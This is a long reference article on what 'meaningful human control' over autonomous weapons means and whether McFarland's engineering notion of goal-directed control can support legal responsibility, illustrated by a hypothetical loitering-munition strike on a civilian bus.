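# The meaning of "control" over autonomous weapons and whether it can ground legal accountability

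## Autonomous weapons and what the law needs to hold someone responsible

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The definition covers only autonomy in these two critical functions, so it excludes a drone that navigates by itself but strikes only the target a person has picked. Armed forces have had simple autonomous weapons for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and the category is growing. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, which detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported a Ukrainian developer's claim, not officially confirmed, that drones in one test chose and killed targets with no human oversight.

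Governments, lawyers, engineers and philosophers mostly agree that autonomous weapons should stay under human control, but they mean different things by it. An engineer may count programming the weapon as control, while a lawyer may ask whether a particular person could have stopped a particular strike. The usual phrase, "meaningful human control", has spread widely since the organisation Article 36 introduced it in 2013, but *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021) found limited agreement on what it means. This vagueness is most damaging when a court has to decide who, if anyone, is responsible for a wrongful death.

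### What counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense uses roughly the definition above, and adds that a weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and note that many states, campaign groups and scholars share it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes the mechanism in more detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties like heat, shape, speed or weight. When the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. This process does not require artificial intelligence, and a landmine counts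 as an autonomous weapon. The legally important consequence is that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a report with an agreed characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. The characterisation covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how states had disagreed a year earlier over whether to include "identify", with several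 delegations content to list only "select and engage". The wording matters because the more tasks a definition lists, the fewer weapons perform all of them unaided.

The Group's chair read two understandings into the record, preserved in an automatic United Nations transcript, that settle some likely disputes. First, whether a weapon is covered depends on what it is capable of, not on the purpose it was designed for. Second, a system is still autonomous if people name only a class of targets and leave it to determine which objects within that class to strike. The chair contrasted this with a specific group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning the attack have identified themselves. Lundgren and Wood think the capability wording is too broad, since an interceptor built purely to destroy missiles is also "capable of" killing people when debris lands on a town.

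The ICRC's category of autonomous weapons excludes software that only helps a person decide. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* for widening the category so that software which assigns targets to a whole force counts as an autonomous weapon in its own right once it can select and engage targets without an operator.

### In, on and off the loop

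Military writers sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing to attack it and attacking. When a person is in the loop, they must approve each attack. When a person is on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while they watch and can stop it. When people are off the loop, nobody can intervene after launch.

The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is not firm. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. A commander can switch it off, but the entry still places the gun out of the loop because it selects and engages targets on its own, and treats the difference as one of degree. On the stricter usage adopted here, a sentry gun with a watcher and a working switch is on the loop. But the switch helps only if the watcher has time to use it, and the entry points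 out that human reactions are far slower than defences like the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome. A weapon classed as on the loop can therefore be out of the loop in practice.

### The dispute over "automated" and "autonomous"

Some engineers and governments would call most existing systems automated rather than autonomous. They use "automated" for a machine that follows fixed rules and always responds to the same input in the same way, and "autonomous" for one that works out its own course of action. In 2017, British doctrine reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. A softer definition replaced this one in 2022. In 2016, France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems with no link at all to the chain of command.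 In 2018, China listed characteristics of such weapons, including that they cannot be terminated once started.

Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions. They quote a warning from the UN's disarmament research institute that states will look for a definition that suits their interests, and the British example fits this rather well. Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition requires an artificial agent that can change its internal states to pursue a goal, and that may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could adequately test a weapon that rewrites its own rules, so a definition built on that ability makes autonomous weapons illegal by definition. The objection is sound against definitions that require learning in the field, but weaker against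 Taddeo and Blanchard's, which makes rule-changing optional and requires only changes to internal states, something plenty of ordinary software does.

The Group of Governmental Experts remarked in 2018 that autonomy is a spectrum, which makes any purely technical threshold hard to defend. Where the threshold is set matters a great deal for a ban but less for responsibility. Someone who lays a mine and someone who launches a learning drone have both started a process without choosing the victim. A court faces that difficulty in both cases, though learning makes it worse because the outcome is harder to foresee.

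### Three rules for attackers

International humanitarian law is the law that governs how armed conflict is fought. It places three main duties on people who attack:

- Distinction: they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so a pilot may bomb a tank but not a market.
- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, so a gunner may not level a full apartment block to kill one sentry.
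- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify targets, to keep civilian harm to a minimum and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so a crew that sees that its "supply truck" is an ambulance must break off.

A tank is a military objective by nature, but other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, and they can lose that status within minutes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying only civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

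All three rules assume that somebody judges a particular attack in its circumstances, and the ICRC insists that this is always a human. In its view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, because no human judgment can enter afterwards. It concludes that the user must assess, at that moment, every strike the weapon might carry out across the whole area and period, taking account of all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC concedes that lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The answer affects the moment at which a court would examine what the user knew.

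The duty to call off an attack is also a problem for weapons that nobody can recall. According to the ICRC, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another available weapon would have made feasible. On that reading, an attacker may have to justify choosing a weapon that cannot be recalled.

### Four forms of responsibility

A breach of these rules does not by itself make any particular person liable. The law can hold someone responsible for a death in several ways, and Boutin stresses that more than one can apply to the same death.

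To establish individual criminal responsibility, a prosecutor must prove that a particular person committed or contributed to a prohibited act with the mental element the crime requires, such as intent or knowledge.

To establish command responsibility, a prosecutor must prove that a superior had effective control over subordinates, knew of their crimes (or, under some statutes, should have known) and failed to prevent or punish them. "Effective control" means the real ability to prevent or punish those crimes. The term applies to control over people and not over munitions, which are not subordinates and cannot be punished.

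To establish state responsibility, a claimant must prove that the conduct is attributable to the state and breached one of its international obligations. Boutin notes that the claimant need not show damage and that the breach may have occurred long before the weapon was used, for example when the state bought it without checking that it can comply with the law. State responsibility has its own "effective control" test for when the acts of a private group count as a state's acts. This test has little in common with the command test except the name, and it rarely comes up for regular soldiers because their official conduct is already attributable to the state.

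To establish civil liability under domestic law, a claimant must usually prove that the defendant's fault or defective product caused the harm. Except where developers deliberately program a weapon to break the law, Boutin considers civil liability fairer to them than prosecution, because most failures come from a mixture of design choices, human error and circumstances that the programmer never saw. In some countries, immunities for armed forces and their suppliers block such claims.

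These routes can lead to different results. A state may owe reparation for a death even if no individual had the mental state required for a crime. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful death.

### Five questions to ask of any definition of control

Command responsibility is the only one of the four forms that always requires proof of control over others, but all four depend on facts that a good definition of control should help establish. Five questions follow from the elements above. They are this reference's own working test, and no court or treaty applies them as a set.

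1. Who had control? Each form of responsibility needs a bearer: a person, a superior, a state or a company. The machine cannot be one. The draft text before the Group in March 2026 recognised that responsibility cannot pass to machines, a point that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *Box V* (2026), welcomed.
2. When did they have it? A defendant must have the guilty state of mind at the time of the act, and a superior is at fault only for failing to act while able to.
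3. Over what? The object might be one strike, the whole two-hour operation, the weapon's design or the conduct of other people. Control over one of these is no proof of control over another.
4. How much was enough? Liability is a yes-or-no matter in the end, so a definition that makes control a matter of degree has to supply a threshold.
5. How could it be proved? A prosecutor needs evidence that satisfies a criminal court, such as orders, test reports or the weapon's own records. A form of control that leaves no trace is of little use there.

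A definition can fail some of these and still serve its own purpose well. An engineer who wants a more reliable weapon, for example, does not need to answer the fifth.

### The bus case

In a hypothetical armed conflict, a commander sends a group of loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target) to attack armoured vehicles in a 10 km by 10 km area for two hours. Nobody can recall them after launch. One dives onto a civilian bus and destroys it, killing passengers. The bus never had any military use.

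Four people were involved in this. Long before, a programmer wrote the software that matches sensor readings to the profile of an armoured vehicle. An official approved the weapon for service. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, and a US bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would have a named Pentagon office certify certain autonomous weapons before deployment. The commander chose the type of target, the area and the duration, and the operator launched the munitions on the commander's order.

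The munitions are autonomous under the Group's characterisation because the commander named a class of vehicles and left the munitions to select individual vehicles within it. They are also off the loop. Under British doctrine of 2017, they would probably have counted as automated.

The order is not obviously reckless, because armoured vehicles are military objectives by nature, the only kind of target against which the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons. The problem is the area the weapon covers and how long it operates. A bus travelling at 50 km/h crosses 10 km in twelve minutes, so one that was well outside the area at launch could enter and leave it several times within the two hours. Even accurate information about the roads at launch would be a poor guide to the traffic an hour later. The ICRC would confine such weapons to places without civilians. In a similar example, it says that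 activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack, and so unlawful, if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Whether the commander broke the law therefore depends on what was foreseeable at launch, which cannot be settled by the destruction of the bus alone.

The case does not specify why the munition struck the bus or what each of the four knew. The cause might be a software fault, a profile that was too broad, smoke over the road or deliberate deception by the enemy. The four could also differ in what they knew. If trials had shown that the munition misidentified one bus in fifty as an armoured vehicle, an official who read that figure and approved the weapon anyway would be in a very different position from an operator who had never seen it.

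## Control as directing a machine toward goals people have set

Control engineers study how to make machines and processes behave as people want them to. In their sense of the word, control does not require anyone to be watching or able to step in, so a thermostat controls the temperature of a room even while everyone in the house is asleep. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar with a background in mechanical engineering and information technology, has brought this sense into the debate on autonomous weapons. McFarland concludes that the software in such a weapon is a means by which people control it, even when nobody can intervene after launch.

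Goal-directed control means shaping a machine's behaviour toward goals that people have set. If this view is right, programming a weapon is a way of controlling it, and the weapon can be under control even when its operator is off the loop. The view still appears in current debate. In July 2026, JURIST quoted McFarland as an example of commentators who are more permissive about human supervision.

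### The engineer's definition

*Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (McFarland, 2016) cites Bubnicki's *Modern Control Theory* (2005), a textbook on the design of computer control systems, for the basic vocabulary. Bubnicki generalises from examples such as steering a vehicle, heating a furnace, setting the dose of a medicine and running a company, and defines control as "a goal-oriented action". Every such action has a subject, which Bubnicki calls the controller, and an object that is acted upon, which Bubnicki calls the control plant.

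"Plant" and "controller" are both broad terms. A plant may be a device or a process, such as the flow of materials through a business. A controller is whatever executes the control algorithm, the rule for choosing the next action, and Bubnicki includes human operators. Bubnicki concedes that both are "imprecise terms", which does little harm in a textbook but may cause problems in court.

Three kinds of variable describe what happens to the plant. The controlled variable, *y*, is the quantity that the goal concerns, such as the temperature inside the furnace. The controlling variable, *u*, is what the controller can change, such as the voltage at the heater. Disturbances, *z*, are the other influences on *y*, such as the temperature outside. Two formulas connect them:

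- The plant model, *y* = Φ(*u*, *z*), describes how the plant reacts.
- The control algorithm, *u* = Ψ(*w*), gives the controller's action for any information *w* that it receives.

A plant model and a control algorithm can look the same on paper, but Bubnicki points out that they have different origins. Engineers can obtain the model by observing an existing plant. A designer prescribes the algorithm, and a computer or a person then carries it out. The algorithm therefore has an author, and McFarland's argument starts from that fact.

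### Once round the loop of a gun turret

Suppose a gunner has to keep a gun pointed at a moving boat. The controlled variable *y* is the barrel's bearing, and the required value *y\** is the boat's bearing. The gunner tries to keep the difference between them, the control error ε = *y\** − *y*, near zero.

On a hand-operated turret, the gunner looks at the boat, sees that the barrel points too far to the left, turns a handwheel to bring it right, and looks again. On a software-operated turret, a camera measures where the boat is, a computer works out the error and sends a signal to an electric motor, the motor pivots the turret, and the sensors measure again. The parts correspond one to one:

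| Part of the loop | Hand-operated turret | Software-operated turret |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Gun and rotating mount | Gun and rotating mount |
| Sensor | Gunner's eyes | Camera and position sensor |
| Controller | Gunner | Computer running the control software |
| Actuator (what moves the plant) | Gunner's arms and a handwheel | Electric motor |
| Feedback | Gunner looks again | Sensors measure again |

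A simple control algorithm makes the turret turn at a speed proportional to the error: d*y*/d*t* = *k*ε. If *k* is 2 per second, a barrel that is 10° off turns at 20° per second and slows to 2° per second when it is 1° off. If the boat crosses at a steady 4° per second, the barrel settles 2° behind it, because a 2° error makes the turret turn as fast as the boat moves. Doubling *k* would halve the lag, but Bubnicki warns that a controller that reacts too strongly can cause ever larger oscillations in the error. The designer chooses *k* before anyone goes to sea, and that choice determines how far the barrel will trail any boat that crosses at a given speed.

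Engineers call this a closed loop because the results of each action feed back into the next. A loitering munition that nobody can recall is off the loop in military terms, but it is full of closed loops in the engineering sense. Letendre (2020), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an introduction to control theory for lawyers, notes that a complex robot runs thousands of them at once. Bubnicki treats the difference between manual and automatic execution as fairly minor, and gives more weight to whether the controller follows an explicit algorithm or relies on imprecise experience. From that point of view, replacing the gunner with a computer changes who or what executes the control, but the control remains.

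Aiming is not a critical function, though, and the turret example leaves out the difficult part, which is where the aiming loop gets its input command, *y\**. Letendre lists three possible sources for a robot's input command: a person acting in real time, a mission plan drawn up beforehand, or another subsystem of the robot. In an autonomous weapon, one piece of software converts a general instruction ("attack armoured vehicles in this area") into the position of a particular vehicle and passes it to the software that steers.

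An engineer can treat target selection as a higher-level control problem with its own goal. Bubnicki describes complex systems built this way, with a coordinating computer above several local ones. The definition can therefore extend to the critical functions, provided that somebody can write the goal down. The goal for a turret is a number, but "strike only lawful targets" is a classification that depends on context. When engineers cannot model the plant well enough, Bubnicki usually advises relaxing the goal until it is attainable. The owner of a furnace can accept a wider range of temperatures, but an attacker cannot relax the rule of distinction and must instead narrow the mission or choose another weapon.

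### The argument that autonomous control is human control

McFarland set out the argument most directly in July 2018, in a post on the ICRC's law blog, which carries a disclaimer that its posts do not represent the organisation's position. It runs as follows:

1. People write the software. The instructions embody a decision process that people have defined, even if it differs from the process a person would follow.
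2. The software determines the weapon's behaviour, including whether and when it attacks, "barring malfunctions".
3. Autonomous control is therefore an exercise of human control, whether or not anyone is in a position to oversee the weapon or intervene.

The conclusion also requires that whoever determines a machine's behaviour through instructions controls it. McFarland leaves this premise mostly implicit, but it follows from the engineering definition of control. A lawyer who takes control to mean being able to stop a particular strike can accept that people write the software and that the software determines what the weapon does, and still deny that anyone controlled the weapon. The lawyer and McFarland would disagree only about what "control" means.

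McFarland argues that armed forces choose between a decision that a person makes during the attack and a decision process that people specified earlier and a machine executes. He considers it misleading to describe this as a choice between a human decision and a machine decision. People still decide to attack, but the kind of decision they make can change. The operator of an autonomous weapon may still pick individual targets, or may make only broad, "policy-like" decisions and leave the individual ones to the software.

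McFarland (2020), in *Is an Autonomous Weapon System Just a Machine?*, contrasts a "mechanistic" view of autonomous weapons, as weapons with very capable computer control, with an "anthropomorphic" view of them as stand-ins for soldiers. McFarland opposes the anthropomorphic view, which is more common than it may seem. Lawyers who take the mechanistic view ask whether a state and its forces can meet their obligations while using the weapon, as they would with any other, whereas those who take the anthropomorphic view ask whether the weapon itself can comply with distinction and proportionality. The mechanistic question is better for accountability, since responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

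One reader of the 2018 post accepted that the conduct of these weapons results from human decisions, but doubted that a programmer's decision to build a certain software architecture corresponds to the weapon's later assessment that a particular object is a military objective. In the bus case it is hard to see how it could, since the programmer never considered that bus or that road. McFarland could answer that people often decide in general terms, as a commander does when ordering fire on an area without knowing where each shell will land. A general decision can still be a human decision, but the person who made it did not necessarily control each of the results.

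In Bubnicki's terms, the weapon steers itself in a closed loop, but the programmer's role looks like open-loop control, in which the controller acts without observing the effects. The programmer receives no signal back during the mission and cannot correct anything. Bubnicki considers open-loop control without any measurement of disturbances to be mainly of theoretical interest. It works in practice only with very good knowledge of the plant (the system being controlled) and no disturbances, and neither condition holds on a battlefield.

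The best defence is that the feedback belongs to the programmer's prescription, because the instructions tell the weapon how to respond to whatever it senses and so deal with disturbances in advance. This holds only for events that the sensors can register and that the programmer provided for. Letendre stresses that a controller acts on a representation built from sensor data, not on the world itself. A robot whose only sensor is a thermal camera represents the world only as temperatures. If a bus and a troop carrier look alike in that representation, feedback will steer the munition onto the bus just as accurately as onto the carrier.

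### From the operator to the developer and the deployer

If control is exercised earlier, different people may exercise it. McFarland argues in the 2016 article that systems programmed to "make decisions" that the law regulates transfer control of those decisions, and responsibility for them, away from the people the law has traditionally seen as decision-makers and toward those responsible for developing and deploying the system. McFarland uses quotation marks because a computer "decides" only in the sense that it initiates an action according to its programming, without a command from the operator.

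This is compatible with the 2018 argument, since on both accounts control stays with people. But "developing and deploying" joins two groups in very different positions. A developer works years in advance, without knowing the war, the place or the enemy, while a commander who deploys the weapon knows all three but may understand little of the software. The commander is also one of the traditional decision-makers, so that person keeps control but exercises it earlier. The article's central claim does not settle how much control each group has, and whether developers could be criminally liable depends on separate rules.

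McFarland's 2016 article suggests that there may be limits to how far the rules of international humanitarian law can appropriately regulate the changed relationship between soldiers and their weapons. McFarland's book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), takes much of its technical chapter from the article and pairs a diagram of a manual weapon system with one of an autonomous system, much like the two turrets above. In the introduction, McFarland limits the book to the critical functions and existing law, and takes no side on whether states should build these weapons. According to Westphal's review, the book's main conclusion is that humanitarian law presents "no impenetrable barriers" to their continued development and use.

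### Meaningful human control as a result to be secured

In McFarland's 2018 post, meaningful human control requires people to use whatever human or technical measures are necessary to ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and respects every legal and ethical constraint. They may use an autonomous system only as far as they can show that it operates in a way that allows this. McFarland does not claim that every programmed weapon is under adequate human control.

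The standard sets strict requirements for results but leaves the means of control open, with no fixed rule that a person must be in or on the loop. A ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles far out at sea might meet it without anybody approving each shot, while the same level of automation over a road with civilian traffic might not. Another reader asked what was "meaningful" about control that works only in a limited range of situations and only if all goes as planned. McFarland replied that the assessment must consider the combined effect of every form of control, including live inputs from an operator and the instructions in the software. Software can therefore contribute to meaningful control, but it is not guaranteed to be enough.

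McFarland also separates the question of control from the familiar objections that killing by machine offends human dignity or the public conscience, and that wars become more likely when a government need not risk its own soldiers. If those arguments succeed, McFarland suggests, states could require a minimum of human involvement for its own sake. The distinction is useful because a weapon might carry out a commander's lawful intent perfectly and still offend human dignity, while having a person press a button before every strike might satisfy the concern about dignity without making the strikes more accurate.

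The demand to "ensure" the outcome is harder to interpret. The condition that people be able to show how the system operates suggests that the measures should be judged by the evidence available before the attack. This is more reasonable than the literal reading, under which any unlawful strike would prove the measures inadequate and no weapon of any kind could meet the test.

In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, a summary of a 2022 journal article, McFarland separates two senses of control that the 2018 argument had nearly merged. McFarland notes that developers use the term as control theory does, but the paper is about regulatory control, the capacity of people to ensure that a system behaves in specific or at least tightly constrained ways. McFarland quotes a 2021 summary by the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, which lists what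 this might involve: predictability, training, limits on time and area, and a person's ability to deactivate the weapon.

Any weapon that runs human-written software is under control in the engineering sense, but its users may or may not have regulatory control over it. The paper also grants that AI systems are often inscrutable and hard to predict, so their users have to rely partly on trust. McFarland describes two views of how trust relates to control. They can be seen as substitutes, so that more trust permits less formal control, or as complements that can strengthen each other. McFarland tentatively proposes that the law should set limits without dictating how designers meet them, and that designers should make sure operators never have to trust a system beyond those limits.

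Software can determine what a weapon does even when nobody can predict what that will be. If the users cannot foresee what the instructions will produce, knowing that a person wrote them gives little assurance that the weapon will do what its commander intends.

### Weapons that learn

Machine learning is the strongest challenge to the premise that human-written software determines a weapon's behaviour. McFarland anticipates this challenge, arguing that the software determines the result whether it describes a fixed set of steps or a process by which the weapon learns how to approach a task.

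This leaves out the data from which a weapon learns. The weapon's response can be written as *a* = *f*(*s*, θ), where *s* stands for the sensor readings and θ for the stored numbers that learning adjusts. People write *f* and the learning procedure *L*, but θ also depends on the data *D*, since θ = *L*(*D*). If learning stops before deployment, engineers choose *D* and can test the finished weapon. If learning continues in the field, *D* also includes whatever the weapon encounters, some of which the enemy will cause. In that case, people still wrote all of the code but did not supply all of the data that determine the response.

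Even a weapon that has stopped learning raises a milder form of the problem. The 2016 article describes training as inductive and "error-prone", because real situations inevitably differ in some ways from the training examples. Learning in the field adds difficulties. Letendre notes that in reinforcement learning, where a robot tries actions and receives rewards or punishments, the result of an action may come much later or somewhere else, so that the robot fails to credit the action that produced it. A weapon could therefore learn the wrong lesson from a successful mission even if all its components worked.

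In *Autonomy*, Wheeler describes Margaret Boden's proposal that a system is more autonomous the more its own past experience, rather than its initial programming, has shaped its behaviour. In the bus case, two munitions that started with the same code might treat the same bus differently after a month in different places, because their experiences had differed. Letendre similarly distinguishes an ordinary machine, whose actions people design and control completely, from an autonomous robot, which may take direction from people who do not control its every action.

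Still, people can control something without determining everything about it. Wheeler borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that a skilled footballer controls a free kick without controlling the wind, because the player can anticipate the wind and even exploit it. People can sometimes control even a self-controlling system by managing the outside factors that lead it to act predictably. Both examples depend on prediction, which a reader of the 2018 post thought was missing. The reader wrote that the programmers might have control up to the point where the machine learned, but asked how they could anticipate what it would learn.

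McFarland replied that developers must regulate the learning in advance. They would have to constrain the behaviours a weapon could acquire, so that anything it learned was sure to comply with the law, and validate and verify the learning component like any other program. This is a sensible engineering requirement, but it replaces the original premise that the software fixes what the weapon does with the weaker claim that people fix the limits within which it acts.

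Limits on where and when a weapon may strike are much easier to guarantee than limits on what it may strike. Engineers can add a separate, fixed check that stops a munition from striking outside a 10 km square or after two hours. Because the check depends only on position and time, they can verify it without understanding anything the munition has learned. To apply a limit such as "never strike a civilian vehicle", however, the munition has to recognise civilian vehicles, and learning changes how it does so. Engineers can measure how often it errs on a set of test images, but the error rate may be different in smoke, for an unfamiliar model of bus, or if the weapon has gone on learning since the test. The reply is therefore weakest on what a weapon may strike, the question that the legal rule of distinction governs.

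McFarland acknowledged that two questions remained open. The first is whether developers must anticipate every possible change in behaviour or only keep behaviour within acceptable limits. The second is whether lawyers must review a weapon again each time it learns something significant or should review the learning process itself. *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023) confirms that learning after deployment greatly complicates the legal review of new weapons. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is stricter, arguing that retraining or continuous learning should trigger the duty to review again because the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers reviewed.

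Even updates that people make deliberately can strain this process. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* (2025) describes a symposium where participants discussed an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives. The attacker quickly updates the software, and the enemy then changes the disguise. Each update has an identifiable human author, so it fits McFarland's argument, but it also changes the weapon that somebody approved.

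### Who had control in the bus case

The programmer and the commander most clearly had goal-directed control. The programmer wrote the prescription that turned sensor readings into strikes. The commander set the goal by choosing the type of target, the area and the two-hour period, which is a good example of what McFarland means by a policy-like decision. On this account, people could have controlled the munitions even though nobody could recall them.

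The other two are harder to place. The operator literally deployed the munitions, and McFarland would count activating a weapon, knowing that it may attack, as a human decision about force. But the operator acted on an order and may have chosen none of the settings. The official who approved the weapon neither wrote its instructions nor set this mission's goal. A broad reading of "persons responsible for deploying" might include the official, whose job was to check whether the weapon could be used lawfully.

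Whether the strike on the bus was under human control also depends on what caused it. If the target profile was too broad, the munition did what its software specified, so the strike was an exercise of human control even though nobody wanted it. This follows from defining control as action directed at a goal, since such action can fail to achieve the goal. Smoke over the road and deception by the enemy would both be disturbances, which the programmer may or may not have provided for. A broken sensor would fall under "barring malfunctions", so the argument would not show that anyone controlled that strike. A coding mistake is harder to classify, because the software runs exactly as somebody wrote it but not as they meant it, and McFarland's post does not say whether this counts as a malfunction.

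In the commander's case, the stricter standard of meaningful human control is more informative than whether there was any control at all. Liivoja, Massingham, McFarland and colleagues explain that the law requires users to be reasonably confident about how an autonomous weapon will operate before they deploy it. The commander would need evidence that these munitions could tell buses from armoured vehicles in the conditions likely over those two hours. Without that evidence, the commander should have chosen a smaller area, a shorter time or a weapon with a live link to an operator. The operation could then have lacked meaningful human control on McFarland's reading, even though the commander exercised control in the engineering sense throughout.

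If the munitions had kept learning in the field, the official's position would change too. The test reports would describe the weapon as it was on the day of approval, but the munition that hit the bus might have been recognising vehicles quite differently by then.

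## Whether that definition is precise enough for legal responsibility

Bubnicki's definition of control works well for people who design control systems. Lundgren and Wood argue that people should judge a definition by its purpose, particularly when it describes something people have made. A court has a very different purpose. It usually already knows that people built and launched the weapon, and it has to decide whether one of them is answerable for a particular death.

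In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2016) doubts that the word "control" alone can help much with this. People can control an actor or an action, either by checking it or by commandeering it. With an automated car, an engineer might picture a loop of sensors and actuators, a lawyer might picture a grant of authority, as from a principal to an agent, and the public might picture a runaway vehicle. When the engineering body SAE defined levels of driving automation, it avoided the general term and specified what the driver and the system each do at every level. Smith adds that a careful definition does not remove the word's other meanings. Article 36 originally wrote about meaningful human control over individual attacks, but others soon dropped that qualification and applied the phrase to whole weapon systems.

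Smith's advice is that anyone who relies on the word should first describe the control system they have in mind. They should state its goals, inputs, processes and outputs as far as a human designer determines them, and the authority of the people or computers involved as far as the designer does not. For the bus case, the description might look like this:

| Item | In the bus case |
|---|---|
| Goal | Destroy armoured vehicles |
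| Inputs | Sensor readings, position, time since launch |
| Process | Compare the readings with the stored profile of an armoured vehicle |
| Output | A dive onto a vehicle that matches |
| Authority | The commander sets the target type, area and duration; the software settles which matching vehicle to strike; nobody can recall the munition |

This table is more useful to a court than the statement that the munitions were "under control", because a lawyer can ask who was responsible for each row. However, the first row lacks a tolerance. Engineers normally attach one to a goal, such as keeping a furnace within five degrees of a set temperature, but nobody in this case has stated how many other vehicles the munitions may destroy by mistake.

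### Many controllers, at many times

Under the goal-directed definition, many people control these munitions, certainly the programmer and the commander, and arguably the operator and the official. "The programmer" is itself a simplification. Hollis (2016), in *Setting the Stage*, quotes Marchant and colleagues, who observe that teams write programs with millions of lines of code and that no member of the team knows the entire program. Nobody can then be certain what a given command will do. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) similarly argues that it is misleading to think of military AI as a single automated weapon, because armed forces mostly combine people and machines in teams.

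As Hollis notes, the law can hold several actors responsible for the same conduct, such as a corporation and its directors, so a long list of controllers is not a defect in itself. But a court also needs a basis for distinguishing between them, and goal-directed control provides very little. The engineer who wrote the steering code and the commander who chose the area both pursued the same goal and shaped what the munitions did.

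Computers also count as controllers in the engineering vocabulary. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) lists five conditions for being a "controlling agent". The agent must cause the controlled thing to act, process data that informs this, select among options, use feedback to monitor and correct the result, and have some independence from other controlling agents. The munition's software appears to meet all five. The programmer and the commander fail the feedback condition once the munitions are in the air. A court that used these conditions to decide who is responsible for the strike would find that the only controller at the moment of impact was a machine, which cannot be responsible. Miller avoids this result by treating machine control as purely causal and reserving moral responsibility for human beings.

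The definition is equally broad about when people had control. The programmer shaped the munitions' behaviour years earlier, the commander while planning, and the operator, if at all, at launch. Control theory gives no reason to treat one of these moments as more important than another, whereas criminal law focuses on the moment of the act.

It is harder to say what people had control over, because goal-directed control is compatible with more than one description of an attack. Smith gives the example of an advanced cluster munition, which splits into submunitions that each look for a single target and shut themselves down if they find none. One can describe this as a human attack on an area, which the machine then restricts, or as a series of attacks that the machine begins. Smith thinks the same ambiguity affects Israel's Harpy, which searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into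 them. Under the first description, the commander in the bus case attacked an area and the munitions narrowed the attack badly. Under the second, a munition began an attack on a bus that the commander had never considered.

Lawyers have a similar problem. According to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, some think the "specific military objective" at which an attack must be directed can be a class of targets, while others think that with autonomous weapons it must be one specific target.

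### How much control is enough

Suppose that 200 vehicles use the roads in the commander's area during the two hours, and 10 of them are military. The software flags 95% of military vehicles as targets, and also flags 2% of civilian vehicles, which is the rate of one bus in fifty imagined earlier. On average:

- Military vehicles flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- Civilian vehicles flagged: 0.02 × 190 = 3.8
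- Civilian share of all flagged vehicles: 3.8 ÷ (9.5 + 3.8) ≈ 29%

The civilian share is high because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones nineteen to one, so even a low error rate produces several mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the software flags at least one civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.98¹⁹⁰, or about 98%. Independence is a strong assumption, because smoke or an unfamiliar model of bus could cause many errors at once. The number of strikes also depends on how many munitions the commander sends.

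This software classifies about 98% of all vehicles correctly (9.5 military and 186.2 civilian, out of 200), but more than a quarter of the vehicles it would attack are civilian. An engineer could truthfully report the first figure, and a lawyer the second. In both descriptions, people have directed the machine toward a goal they chose, and it pursues that goal fairly well. The definition doesn't specify whether this is enough control.

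Engineers could also make the software stricter by requiring a closer match before it flags anything. If it then flagged 80% of military vehicles and 0.2% of civilian ones, it would flag 8 military vehicles and 0.38 civilian ones on average. The civilian share of flagged vehicles would fall to about 4.5%, but the munitions would miss two armoured vehicles in ten. Both settings count as goal-directed control. Somebody has to choose between them, and that choice may matter more to a court than the fact that someone wrote the software.

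A defender of the definition could say that control comes in degrees and that the stricter setting gives people more of it. This seems right, at least if the goal includes sparing civilians. A court could then rank the two settings by degree of control, but it would also need a cut-off to decide whether a defendant is liable, and the ranking does not provide one.

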